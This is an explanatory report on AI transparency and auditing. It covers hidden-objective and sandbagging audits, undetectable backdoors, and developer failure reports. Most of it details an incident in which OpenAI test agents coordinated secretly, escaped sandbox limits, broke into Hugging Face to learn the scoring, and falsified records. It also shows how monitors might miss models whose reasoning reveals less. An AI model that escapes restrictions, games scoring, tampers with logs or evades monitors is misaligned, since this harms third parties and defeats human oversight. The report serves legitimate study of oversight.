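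The five companies with open weights outscored the eight others on average, but they fell into two groups. IBM (95) and AI21 Labs (66) averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more prominent, averaged 30. Writer, which keeps the weights of its main model private, scored 72, higher than four of the five open developers.

This is possible because publishing the weights earns only one of the 100 points, the same as disclosing how much water the company used in training or how it organises its staff. The Index is a good guide to how much a company documents, which is useful to regulators and customers, but a high score does not mean that outsiders can check how the model behaves. The Index also leaves out non-commercial developers, so OLMo and Apertus don't appear.

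Some of the missing information is relevant to how a model behaves. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much of its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model. If the test questions were in the training data, the model's score may overstate how well it will do on new ones. Someone with the full training data could search it for the questions, but only IBM released even its training code.

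The EU's AI Act may lead to slightly more disclosure, since it requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reviewed five summaries and gave four a passing grade, with Apertus the best. It found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. A summary can help publishers find out whether a developer used their work, but nobody can search it for a test question or for the source of an answer.

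### Searching a model for a hidden objective

Researchers can measure how much access helps by planting a fault in a model and asking others to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers in place of human judges. The researchers trained a language model on documents describing errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors and to hide this. The model also exploited errors it had only read about, and it added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong.

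Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages through an API and did not find it. The successful teams tested the model's behaviour, examined its activations and searched the training data.

The result favours openness, but there were only four teams, and the successful ones had both weights and data. The data included the documents about the scoring errors, so a team that found those documents had much of the answer. A typical open-weight model comes without such documents, and the experiment can't show that the weights alone would have been enough.

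In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues prepared five models, some of which deliberately did worse on tests than they could. Investigators could not reliably tell which ones, even though they could do more than query the models through an interface. After the game, the researchers found that training a model on a single correct demonstration could restore the hidden ability. Such training requires the weights or the developer's help. It also sometimes improved honest models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back.

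Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *AuditBench*. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each to show one of 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They combined two ways of implanting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to reveal it, to produce 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses at the behaviour at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

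The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model under investigation and set its system prompt. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a helper model write many opening passages, which the investigated model continued as plain text, outside the usual conversation format. Two related tools did nearly as well. One made the investigated model write the user's next message (53.2%), and the other dictated the first words of its reply (51.6%).

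Sheshadri and colleagues call these three tools black-box because they work without access to the model's internals. But all three depend on control over the exact text that the model receives, which chat products seldom allow. A provider could offer this control through an API, but anyone who has downloaded the weights already has it.

The tools that read or altered activations did less well. On average, they raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the researchers had implanted the behaviour with documents and used the weaker of the two concealment methods. Against the stronger method, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than without them. One tool, which altered activations to make the model's answers more honest, cut overall success to 22.3%. It often made the model confess to faults it did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions.

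Access to a model's internals helped more in some cases than the averages suggest. One set of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In one version of the experiment, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model. It found it in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into components that people can often match to topics. The tool identified components related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy. Even in this case, two of the black-box tools did better, with 15 of 16 each.

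The agent may also have used its tools poorly. When the hidden behaviour was cheating on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed components related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent still failed to guess the behaviour. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger agent or a human expert might learn more from the same evidence. However, every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often an auditor would wrongly report a hidden behaviour in a normal model.

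### Planted behaviours and natural ones

Users mostly face faults that nobody planted, and these are probably harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that they implanted each behaviour with a short, narrow round of training. Earlier research found that such training changes a small, easily interpreted part of what goes on in a model. A fault that emerges from the main training run may be spread more widely.

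The tools' success also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviours. They trained half of the models on 40,000 documents that described the behaviour, and the other half on sample conversations that showed it. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on the models trained on documents. It helped much less with the models trained on conversations, and hardly at all when those models also had the stronger training in concealment. For that last group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A model trained on descriptions of its own fault can reproduce them when someone asks it to continue a text, but a chatbot that gives bad tax advice has probably not been trained on descriptions of that fault.

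An auditor looking for a planted fault also knows that there is exactly one and that it can be described in a sentence. A real model may have thousands of small weaknesses, or none that matters for a given use. Natural faults should be easier to find in one respect, because nobody has trained the model to hide them, but for the same reason ordinary testing should be able to find them. Where researchers have studied natural behaviour, tools that read activations did not help people predict it.

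### Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

Better tools might succeed where those in these experiments failed, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that sometimes they would not. They imagined a client, such as a bank, that hires a dishonest contractor to train a model. The contractor plants a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get the answer they want by slightly changing an input.

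They proved one result for a client who can only send inputs to the model and another for a client who has everything:

- **Access to inputs and outputs.** The contractor can add a backdoor to any model so that no efficient procedure will find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. This assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as the security of the internet already does.
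- **Access to the weights and training data.** For certain simple networks, no efficient procedure can tell a model with a backdoor from a clean one noticeably better than by guessing. This assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, including one related to the problems behind newer encryption methods.

"Efficient" here means that the running time stays manageable as the model grows. These results are more troubling than Rice's theorem because a dishonest developer can deliberately produce models on which every practical inspection fails.

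Their result about full access applies only to networks in which the developer draws one layer of weights at random and trains only what comes after it. Modern language models are not built this way. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to deeper networks, but only if the developer first scrambles the network with a powerful and so far impractical cryptographic technique. A model published in that form would look suspicious even without a backdoor.

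Another reply is that clients may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes ways to do this, but they work only when the correct answers follow a sufficiently regular mathematical rule. A client with the data and the code could also retrain the model herself. In the simple networks, the contractor tampers only with the random numbers used in training, so the backdoor would disappear if she drew her own.

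The theorem also has little to do with ordinary mistakes. A backdoor requires a developer who wants to deceive, and an honest user is very unlikely to enter the secret change that triggers it by accident. The result therefore matters much more to a bank or an army with an adversary than to someone who wants to know when a chatbot will get a date wrong. But nobody can inspect a set of weights, find nothing and conclude that there is no backdoor.

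### The same weights in different software

Even a perfect understanding of the weights would not explain much of what goes wrong when people run open models. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies 705 confirmed failures, drawn from 5,302 reports that users filed on the GitHub pages of the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models before late April 2025. The researchers found these failures by searching the reports for words such as "error" and "crash" and reading the results. Two researchers classified each failure independently.

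| Cause | Failures | Of these, wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Environment, such as incompatible software or too little memory | 320 | 69 |
| The user's settings or misuse of the software | 181 | 70 |
| Bugs in the model's own software | 101 | 63 |
| Damaged files and problems with numerical precision | 83 | 37 |
| Unknown | 20 | 0 |

The environment and the user's settings caused 501 of the 705 failures, or 71%. Most failures were crashes, which are a nuisance but don't mislead anyone. In 239 cases, the program kept running but produced wrong output, such as gibberish or endless repetition. These cases matter more for trust, and the environment and settings caused 58% of them. In one, the output was malformed because an updated tokenizer, the component that splits text into units for the model, was incompatible with a popular program for running models.

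Another common source of trouble was quantisation, in which users round the weights to fewer digits so that a model will fit on cheaper hardware. The rounded model differs slightly from the one the developer tested. A system's behaviour therefore depends on its software, settings and numerical precision as well as its weights, and companies that host the same open model can get different results from it.

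Yu and colleagues have good evidence about what stops people from running open models, but not about how often the models themselves are wrong once they run properly. People go to GitHub when they can't get a program to work. Someone who receives a fluent but false answer about the French Revolution is unlikely to file a report there, and the keyword search might have missed such a report. None of the five categories of cause covers things that a model learned wrongly in training.

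### Who can use the access

Anyone may download an open model, but a large one can be hard to run. Llama 3.3 70B has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, while a typical data-centre chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights. Even at one byte each, they exceed the 640 gigabytes of memory on a server with eight such chips.

Testers with less money can use smaller models, but these are weaker. Mozilla reports that the best model that runs on a single server scored 10 points below the top score on Artificial Analysis's index of model ability, and the best that runs on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named the cost of infrastructure or computing as a challenge with open models, and 18% had difficulty evaluating or comparing them. Non-developers are even less likely to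 run their own tests.

Most people will depend on tests that universities, companies and government institutes carry out, and open weights still help them because others can check those tests. If a laboratory claims that a model gives dangerous medical advice, a rival can download the same file, repeat the test and publish a correction if the result differs. If the model is closed, the provider may have replaced it before anyone can repeat the test.

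The strongest models remain closed. Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, reported that on 1 September 2026 the top four models on Artificial Analysis's index were closed and the next four were open, with the best open model three points behind the leader. Mozilla estimated that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average, and the research group Epoch AI gives the same estimate. The gap in points changes with each release.

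The best open model has roughly the abilities that closed systems had in the spring or early summer. A researcher who studies it may discover weaknesses that closed systems share, since developers use similar methods. But to find out, she has to test each closed system through its interface, and if the system passes, she can't look inside it to investigate further.

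## What explanations of past failures reveal

When a closed system misbehaves, its developer can examine the logs, the model and the training records, while outsiders depend on what the developer discloses, which is sometimes extensive. A failure report can reveal causes that testing through an interface would not uncover, such as a faulty server or a badly chosen reward in training. For the first premise to hold, the reported causes must have produced the behaviour, and a reader must be able to tell from them when it would happen again.

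### The parts of a failure report

A full report contains:

1. a timeline, including when the developer noticed the failure and what it did next;
2. the trigger, which is the event that set the failure off;
3. the underlying cause, without which the trigger would have done no harm;
4. the reason the developer's checks missed it;
5. the remedy;
6. the frequency of the behaviour, as a share of the occasions on which it could have occurred.

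Suppose the tax helpline's AI system starts quoting last year's allowances on 6 April. The trigger is the new tax year, but the underlying cause might be that its search tool ranks pages higher when many other sites link to them, and new pages have few links. An adviser who knows this cause will be careful whenever the law has just changed, not only in April.

The developer can describe this failure from its records, but it has to experiment to establish the cause. It could make the search tool ignore links, change nothing else and ask the same questions again. If the errors stop, and return when it restores the old setting, the explanation is probably right. If the developer also rewrites the system prompt, nobody can tell which change stopped the errors. If the failure is rare, the developer needs many repetitions, because a few conversations without an error could be luck.

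The experiment costs far more when the suspected cause lies in training, because the developer has to retrain the model without it. Developers usually search the training records instead, to see when the behaviour appeared and whether training rewarded it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, wants independent researchers to investigate serious incidents. According to The Decoder, they would examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedy would address the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

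### Flattery from GPT-4o and three faults at Anthropic

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of it praising bad ideas. OpenAI explained most of the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It released the update on 25 April, edited the system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage and began withdrawing the update the next day. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made better use of memory and included fresher data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

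OpenAI acknowledged that it launched the model although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. Automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, but none of the tests the company used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy.

The withdrawal is good evidence that something in the update caused the flattery, but it reversed every change at once, so it can't show which one mattered. OpenAI could have found out by training a model with each of the eight combinations of the three changes and measuring the flattery in each. Its account includes no such comparison, nor any estimate of how many conversations the problem affected.

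OpenAI's fix also dealt with the bad update rather than the general tendency toward sycophancy. In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models, including GPT-4o, for sycophancy and other faults. For Anthropic, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found that every model they studied except OpenAI's o3 struggled with sycophancy to some degree. This result would have been less surprising to someone who had concluded from OpenAI's report that training on user approval is risky than to someone who had noted only that OpenAI had fixed the problem.

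Anthropic published a more complete report that September, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), after weeks of complaints that its Claude models had got worse. It blamed three faults in the software and servers that run the models:

- From 5 August a routing error sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but the share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August, after a routine change to how the company balanced its traffic.
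- From 25 August a misconfigured server sometimes made models produce odd output, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
- A change on the same day exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The software sometimes dropped the most likely next word from consideration.

Anthropic could give figures for the first fault because a routing system records where it sends each request, whereas no system keeps a similar record of unwarranted compliments. However, the 16% figure is the share of requests that went to the wrong server and doesn't measure how many answers got worse.

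The account also explained why users had contradicted one another. With 16% of requests affected, someone who sent ten unrelated requests would have had an 83% chance of meeting the fault at least once. But when a user's first request went to the wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too, so some people met the fault repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

Anthropic had stronger evidence about causes than OpenAI because engineers can switch a server setting back far more easily than they can retrain a model. Anthropic's engineers could also reproduce the compiler bug in isolation. They could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too as a precaution, without having established the cause. The company's routine tests had missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

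Of the reports considered here, this one comes closest to satisfying the first premise. But the conditions described in the report no longer existed once Anthropic had repaired the faults. Readers learned that the quality of answers can fall without warning, but they could not use the report to predict which future answers would be wrong.

### Six cases without a frequency

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI released six reports of misbehaviour by its models during training or evaluation, and promised to publish such cases more systematically. Hürriyet Daily News described two of them. In one, a model uploaded a file of research data to the internet without permission and tried to cite it in its answer, but the citation failed. In the other, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. OpenAI said that models often followed instructions to hide mistakes.

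OpenAI's new framework for reporting incidents covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. An incident can qualify without causing harm or being part of a pattern, and OpenAI now publishes reports before it has settled on a cause or a remedy. Outsiders therefore learn about problems sooner, but a report may not explain a problem well enough for them to predict the next one.

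The company also said that the six cases did not indicate how often its models behave this way. The same report could describe a model that invents financial data in one task in 100, so that someone must check every figure, or one that does so once in ten million tasks and may be more reliable than the person checking. A single confirmed case does show that the behaviour is possible, so it can refute a claim that a model never invents data.

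Developers can look for failures more systematically. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using AI judges to search millions of ChatGPT conversations, starting with those in which the user's mood worsened. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

This method finds examples efficiently, but it would miss most violations if applied only to conversations with unhappy users. If users become unhappy in 5% of conversations, and those conversations are twice as likely as others to contain a violation, they account for only about 10% of all violations. The rest are in conversations where the user seemed content, perhaps because a false answer had pleased them. OpenAI says some of the problems the judges found appeared to be unnoticeable to users.

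### Two accounts of the Hugging Face attack

The most detailed reports so far concern an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without open access to the internet, but they exchanged messages through an internal store of software packages, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own tests on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

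On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, produced the METR report after spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, but OpenAI drew on their findings for its own, so agreement between the two reports is not fully independent confirmation.

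| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to July 2026 | 26 June to 13 July, almost entirely from 7 July |
| Main evidence | Company logs, training records and a review of agents' reasoning | About 1,300 transcripts with reasoning; over 70,000 messages and files |
| Missed warnings | Several, from May onwards | Mostly outside the scope |
| Role of training | Cheating and probing increased during training | Outside the scope |
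| Agents' reasoning | Summarised | Quoted or paraphrased, agent by agent |
| Main motive | Finding solutions to the test | Learning how the test was scored |
| Tampering with records | No effect on the logs its graders and monitors see | Small alterations in about 7% of transcripts |
| Remedies | A plan covering security, monitoring, training and incident response | Outside the scope |

Only OpenAI's account covers the months before the attack in any detail. On 12 May an agent left a note in the package store asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May agents had used the store to reach the internet, and around that time a team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the forbidden access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run could continue.

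The agents' activity crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the routes it knew about and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on these missed chances.

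OpenAI also looked to training for the origins of the behaviour. An internal research model drove most of the attack, and the company had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Some training tasks were impossible to complete as intended. In one, an agent had to set a post's time on a mock social media site that offered no way to do so. The agent took control of part of its environment, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one training run. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but the more serious kinds rose sharply.

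METR's account includes what the agents wrote as they worked. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised that Hugging Face was off limits. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. METR's searches found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

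METR reports that the agents' instructions told them to use only the specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length while looking for ways around it. Because they recognised the limits of their task, clearer instructions might not have been enough.

### Where the explanations differ

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding the answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Hugging Face's own review also concluded that the agents were looking for answers in its datasets. METR, however, thinks that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to generate the code that counted as a correct answer, but they assumed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject a code they had obtained in the wrong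 way.

The agents broke into another company to defeat a check they assumed existed. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the code they already had.

METR's evidence for the motive is only suggestive. An AI analyst classified the reasons of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that 97 showed an interest in the scoring and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, so at least 86 showed both. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scoring for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

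The difference affects the remedy. Keeping solutions off the internet would help if agents break out to copy answers, but they would still have a reason to break out if their aim is to understand the scoring. Removing impossible tasks should help in both cases. OpenAI says that 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

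Even the number of impossible tasks is uncertain. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30% to 40% are impossible, but only 22% went unsolved in OpenAI's results. Either the estimate is too high or some of OpenAI's "correct" answers came from cheating. Cheating is plausible if the scoring program did not check how agents got their answers.

The accounts also seem to conflict about tampering. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified part of the record of their actions, for example by making it show a command they had not run. All the cases it found were small and obvious tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. These statements could both be true if METR received a different set of logs, but it is unclear from the two accounts whether it did. The discrepancy matters because OpenAI's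 plan to catch such behaviour depends on reliable logs.

Neither account establishes which factors caused the attack. OpenAI attributes it to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Its own timeline suggests that the combination was less rare, because agents had been leaving one another messages for weeks, even during ordinary work such as looking for a protein file. OpenAI could test its explanation in a sealed environment by giving one group of agents only solvable tasks, blocking messages in a second group and limiting working time in a third. If the attacks stopped in one group but continued in the others, that would be much better evidence of the cause than the charts of behaviour during training.

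OpenAI ran one experiment of this kind and found that agents' tendency to attack computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the system prompt and surrounding software from its products. The company calls the results preliminary. It changed the prompt and the software together, and it names ChatGPT's software in one passage and that of Codex, its coding product, in another. The result supports the claim that customers face a lower risk than the July tests might suggest, though "could fall" allows for smaller improvements in some cases.

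METR's researchers could not run such experiments on the main model because OpenAI had disabled and encrypted it. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous system, but it also prevented outsiders from testing explanations of what the model had done. The researchers had to work from transcripts, which were too long for three people to read in six days, so they delegated much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also made up about 5% of the attackers. METR caught several mistakes in Sol's work and said it could not rule out that Sol had misled its researchers.

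OpenAI also had some control over what METR published. It could redact any non-public information and allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from agents' reasoning. METR stated that, apart from the redactions noted in its report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of computing on OpenAI's models. It stood by its findings, but admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

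### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI has since expanded a system in which AI monitors review an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The company claims that if this system had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. METR's investigation did not cover safeguards, so OpenAI is the only source for this claim.

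According to OpenAI's timeline, agents first got back onto the internet just after midnight on 8 July and first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face early on 11 July. A monitor therefore had about three days to notice the forbidden activity before the agents extracted any of that data.

The obvious test is to replay the July records in order, using the monitor as it now runs, and note when it first raises an alarm. OpenAI may have done this, but it has not published the procedure or the result. A replay could also overstate how well the monitor works, because the company improved its searches for this type of behaviour after studying the incident, and a system tuned on one attack should recognise that attack. A better test would use misbehaviour the monitor's designers had never seen. Another team could plant new kinds of misbehaviour in ordinary test runs and count how many the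 monitor catches.

OpenAI would need to publish the monitor's rate of false alarms alongside its rate of detection, because a monitor that flagged every agent would also have caught the July attack. False alarms also take staff time. METR says that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If there were 30,000 and the monitor wrongly flagged one in 1,000, staff would receive 30 false alarms, which would take 15 hours to investigate at half an hour each.

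An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. Staff received an alert on 27 June but let the test continue. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, and it could use unannounced drills to check whether they do.

The monitor may also become less effective on newer models. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had evaluated Astra, its next major model, and found that its chain of thought can reveal substantially less about potential misbehaviour. The July agents wrote openly about cheating, so a monitor that would have caught them could still miss a model that cheats in the same way but writes less about it.

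### Predicting the next incident

The events of May and June would have helped people predict those of July. Agents had already sent one another messages, got around the limits on internet access and used other people's Hugging Face credentials. A report in early June could have led readers to expect more of this behaviour, perhaps on a larger scale. Some employees had this information, but the tests continued.

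The August report similarly helps readers make predictions. OpenAI wrote that agents increasingly probed their surroundings during training, particularly when the tools or internet access they expected were missing. OpenAI also said it was restricting internet access across its research systems.

If an agent in a later training run got past an internet filter, a reader of the report could have expected more attempts but could not have known where one would succeed. The time between the agent's first forbidden request and the first alert would help test the claim about monitoring.

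A good explanation of a failure identifies which runs are most at risk. Predicting only that some agent will misbehave somewhere takes little insight, because even if each run has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious incident, a company that carries out a million runs has a 63% chance of at least one. OpenAI's figures imply that the risk is highest when agents have unsolvable tasks and a lot of time to work. That prediction is especially useful because researchers can check it on other models and other tests.

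### Which failures become public

Readers see only the failures that somebody detected and chose to publish. On 4 September, nine days after OpenAI's technical report, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective revealed that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a disused German wiki for software developers. The researchers had reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* includes a statement in which the company said that it had considered the episode similar to cases it had already shared, and that the field had no clear standard for reporting them.

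Even the developer may not know about some failures. On the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz discussed an earlier set of OpenAI disclosures in which models had mostly broken out of their test environments to announce that they had finished a task. He wrote that this looked reassuring, but that models might also break out for other reasons without anyone finding out.

Selection also makes it hard to compare companies. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's documents and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic had described more cases in enough detail for METR to use, so the counts don't show that its models misbehave more often. A customer who judged companies by these counts would favour whichever disclosed least.

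Hindsight also distorts the timeline, because the alert of 27 June looks like an obvious warning to anyone who knows what happened two weeks later. OpenAI does not say how many similar alerts staff received that month or how many were false alarms, and a reader would need both figures to judge whether staff should have stopped the test.

OpenAI also has a commercial interest in how people understand the attack. Its technical report repeatedly says that the July tests lacked the safeguards in its products, and that they would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. This may be correct, and it is relevant to customers. But OpenAI was about to launch Astra, and it chose which experiments to run and publish.

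The case for publishing is still strong. Hugging Face needed to know how the agents had got in, and the maker of the package store needed to repair its software. Other developers can check whether their own models leave messages for one another. An investigator writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence called the incident "a major warning shot", and people can act on that warning only if they know about the incident.

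Published claims can also be corrected. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that in July OpenAI said the models involved included one more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol that it had not yet released. In August OpenAI described the main model as a research prototype of similar size to Sol that it had never intended to release. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, lists other revisions and argues that they don't count against public reporting as long as the organisations date them and explain what changed. The apparent conflict over tampered logs came to light only because two groups had published accounts of the same events.

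Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover the events on the wiki. He wants legislators to extend them, because a company that reports voluntarily can stop. Whether or not they do, OpenAI could make its reports more informative with little extra work, since it has already used AI tools to search millions of training and test runs for misbehaviour. For each case it publishes, it could state how many runs it searched and how many similar cases it found.

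## Whether the disclosed system is the one in use

Code, weights and failure reports help a user only if they describe the system that answers her. Kroll and colleagues point out that people can read a published rule and still doubt that anyone applied it to them. If airport staff pick out a traveller for a search, they may have followed the published rule or acted on a whim, and she can't tell which by reading the rule.

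Disclosed code may differ from the code in use. Many American jurisdictions require voting software to be certified before polling stations use it. But Kroll and colleagues report that in many cases officials ran updated, uncertified versions because of pressure to add features or fix bugs. An expert who had studied only the certified code would not have examined the program in use.

### Sealing a rule in advance

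A cryptographic commitment is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. An agency can use one to fix a rule without publishing it:

1. The agency takes the file that contains the rule and adds a long random number, called the opening key.
2. It puts both through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one.
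3. It publishes the string, for example in a newspaper, before it makes any decisions.
4. If someone later challenges a decision, the agency gives the file and the key to a court, which applies the hash function and compares the result with the newspaper.

If the strings match, the agency had exactly that file when it published the commitment. The string does not reveal the rule, and the random key prevents outsiders from testing guesses about the rule. An agency could still publish a meaningless string or refuse to hand over the key. The court would know that the agency had misbehaved, but not how. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the court could assume the worst.

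A commitment shows that the agency had a rule, but not that it used the rule. To show that it did, the agency also commits to a person's data and to the decision it reached, then supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the committed decision. Anyone can check the proof without learning the rule, the data or the decision.

A method from the 1980s shows how this is possible. It converts the agency's claim into a map that can be coloured in three colours, with no neighbouring regions matching, only if the claim is true. The agency can work out a colouring because it knows the rule and the data. It shuffles the three colours at random and seals each region's colour in a separate commitment. The checker picks two neighbouring regions, and the agency opens their commitments. She sees two different colours and learns nothing else, because the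 agency reshuffles the colours before each round.

If the claim is false, at least one pair of neighbours must match, and she will probably pick it eventually. On a map with 1,000 borders, a cheat could have up to a 99.9% chance of surviving one round, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 rounds. Modern systems are much faster. They also use a hash function to make the checker's choices, so an agency can publish one proof for everybody.

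### The visa lottery

The US State Department runs an annual lottery for about 50,000 permanent-resident visas. It sorts applicants into six regions by country of birth, puts each region's applicants in random order and screens a set number from the top of each list. Some applicants suspect the government of favouring particular people. Winners can face reprisals from people who see the visa as evidence of secret work for the United States. The department has also made mistakes, such as announcing incorrect results in the 2012 lottery because of programming errors.

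Publishing the code would not settle these suspicions. The program appears to take random numbers from the computer's operating system, so a second run would produce different winners. Applicants also don't want their details made public. The department could publish record numbers instead of names, but staff could assign a winning number to a friend after the draw.

Kroll and colleagues propose that the department commit to its code long before the draw, and also commit to the full set of applications. After the draw, it would publish a zero-knowledge proof that running this code on these applications produced the announced winners. An oversight body would separately check that the code does what the law requires.

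An official could still cheat by choosing the random numbers. A program can derive all the random numbers it needs from one starting value, called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same winners. If a friend of the official has a one in 100 chance of winning, the official needs to try about 100 seeds on average to find one that makes the friend win, which a computer can do quickly. The proof would still be valid, because the code does give those winners from that seed.

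The department therefore has to commit to its part of the seed before anyone else contributes. Suppose it seals the number 37, and a public ceremony then draws 85. The seed is the last two digits of the sum, 22 (real seeds are much longer). The department can no longer change its number, and the people running the ceremony don't know it, so neither can steer the result alone. If the department could pick its number after the ceremony, it could produce any seed it liked. An employee of an American lottery association exploited this kind of weakness by installing software on the computer that controlled the draw and using what he learned to buy winning tickets.

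The proof also assumes that the applications are real, but the department could invent applicants and give their places to whomever it wanted. Kroll and colleagues say that preventing this is technically harder, though methods from secure electronic voting could help.

### Clean source code and a compromised program

Even if an agency commits to its source code, its computers run the machine code that a compiler produces from it. Thompson, in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his 1984 Turing Award lecture, explained how someone could use this step to hide a back door. Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described three stages:

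1. He changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added a back door that accepted a password of his choosing. Anyone reading the compiler's source code could still have found this change.
2. He made a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiled a new copy of itself, it added both changes to the copy.
3. He compiled this version, installed it and restored the original source code.

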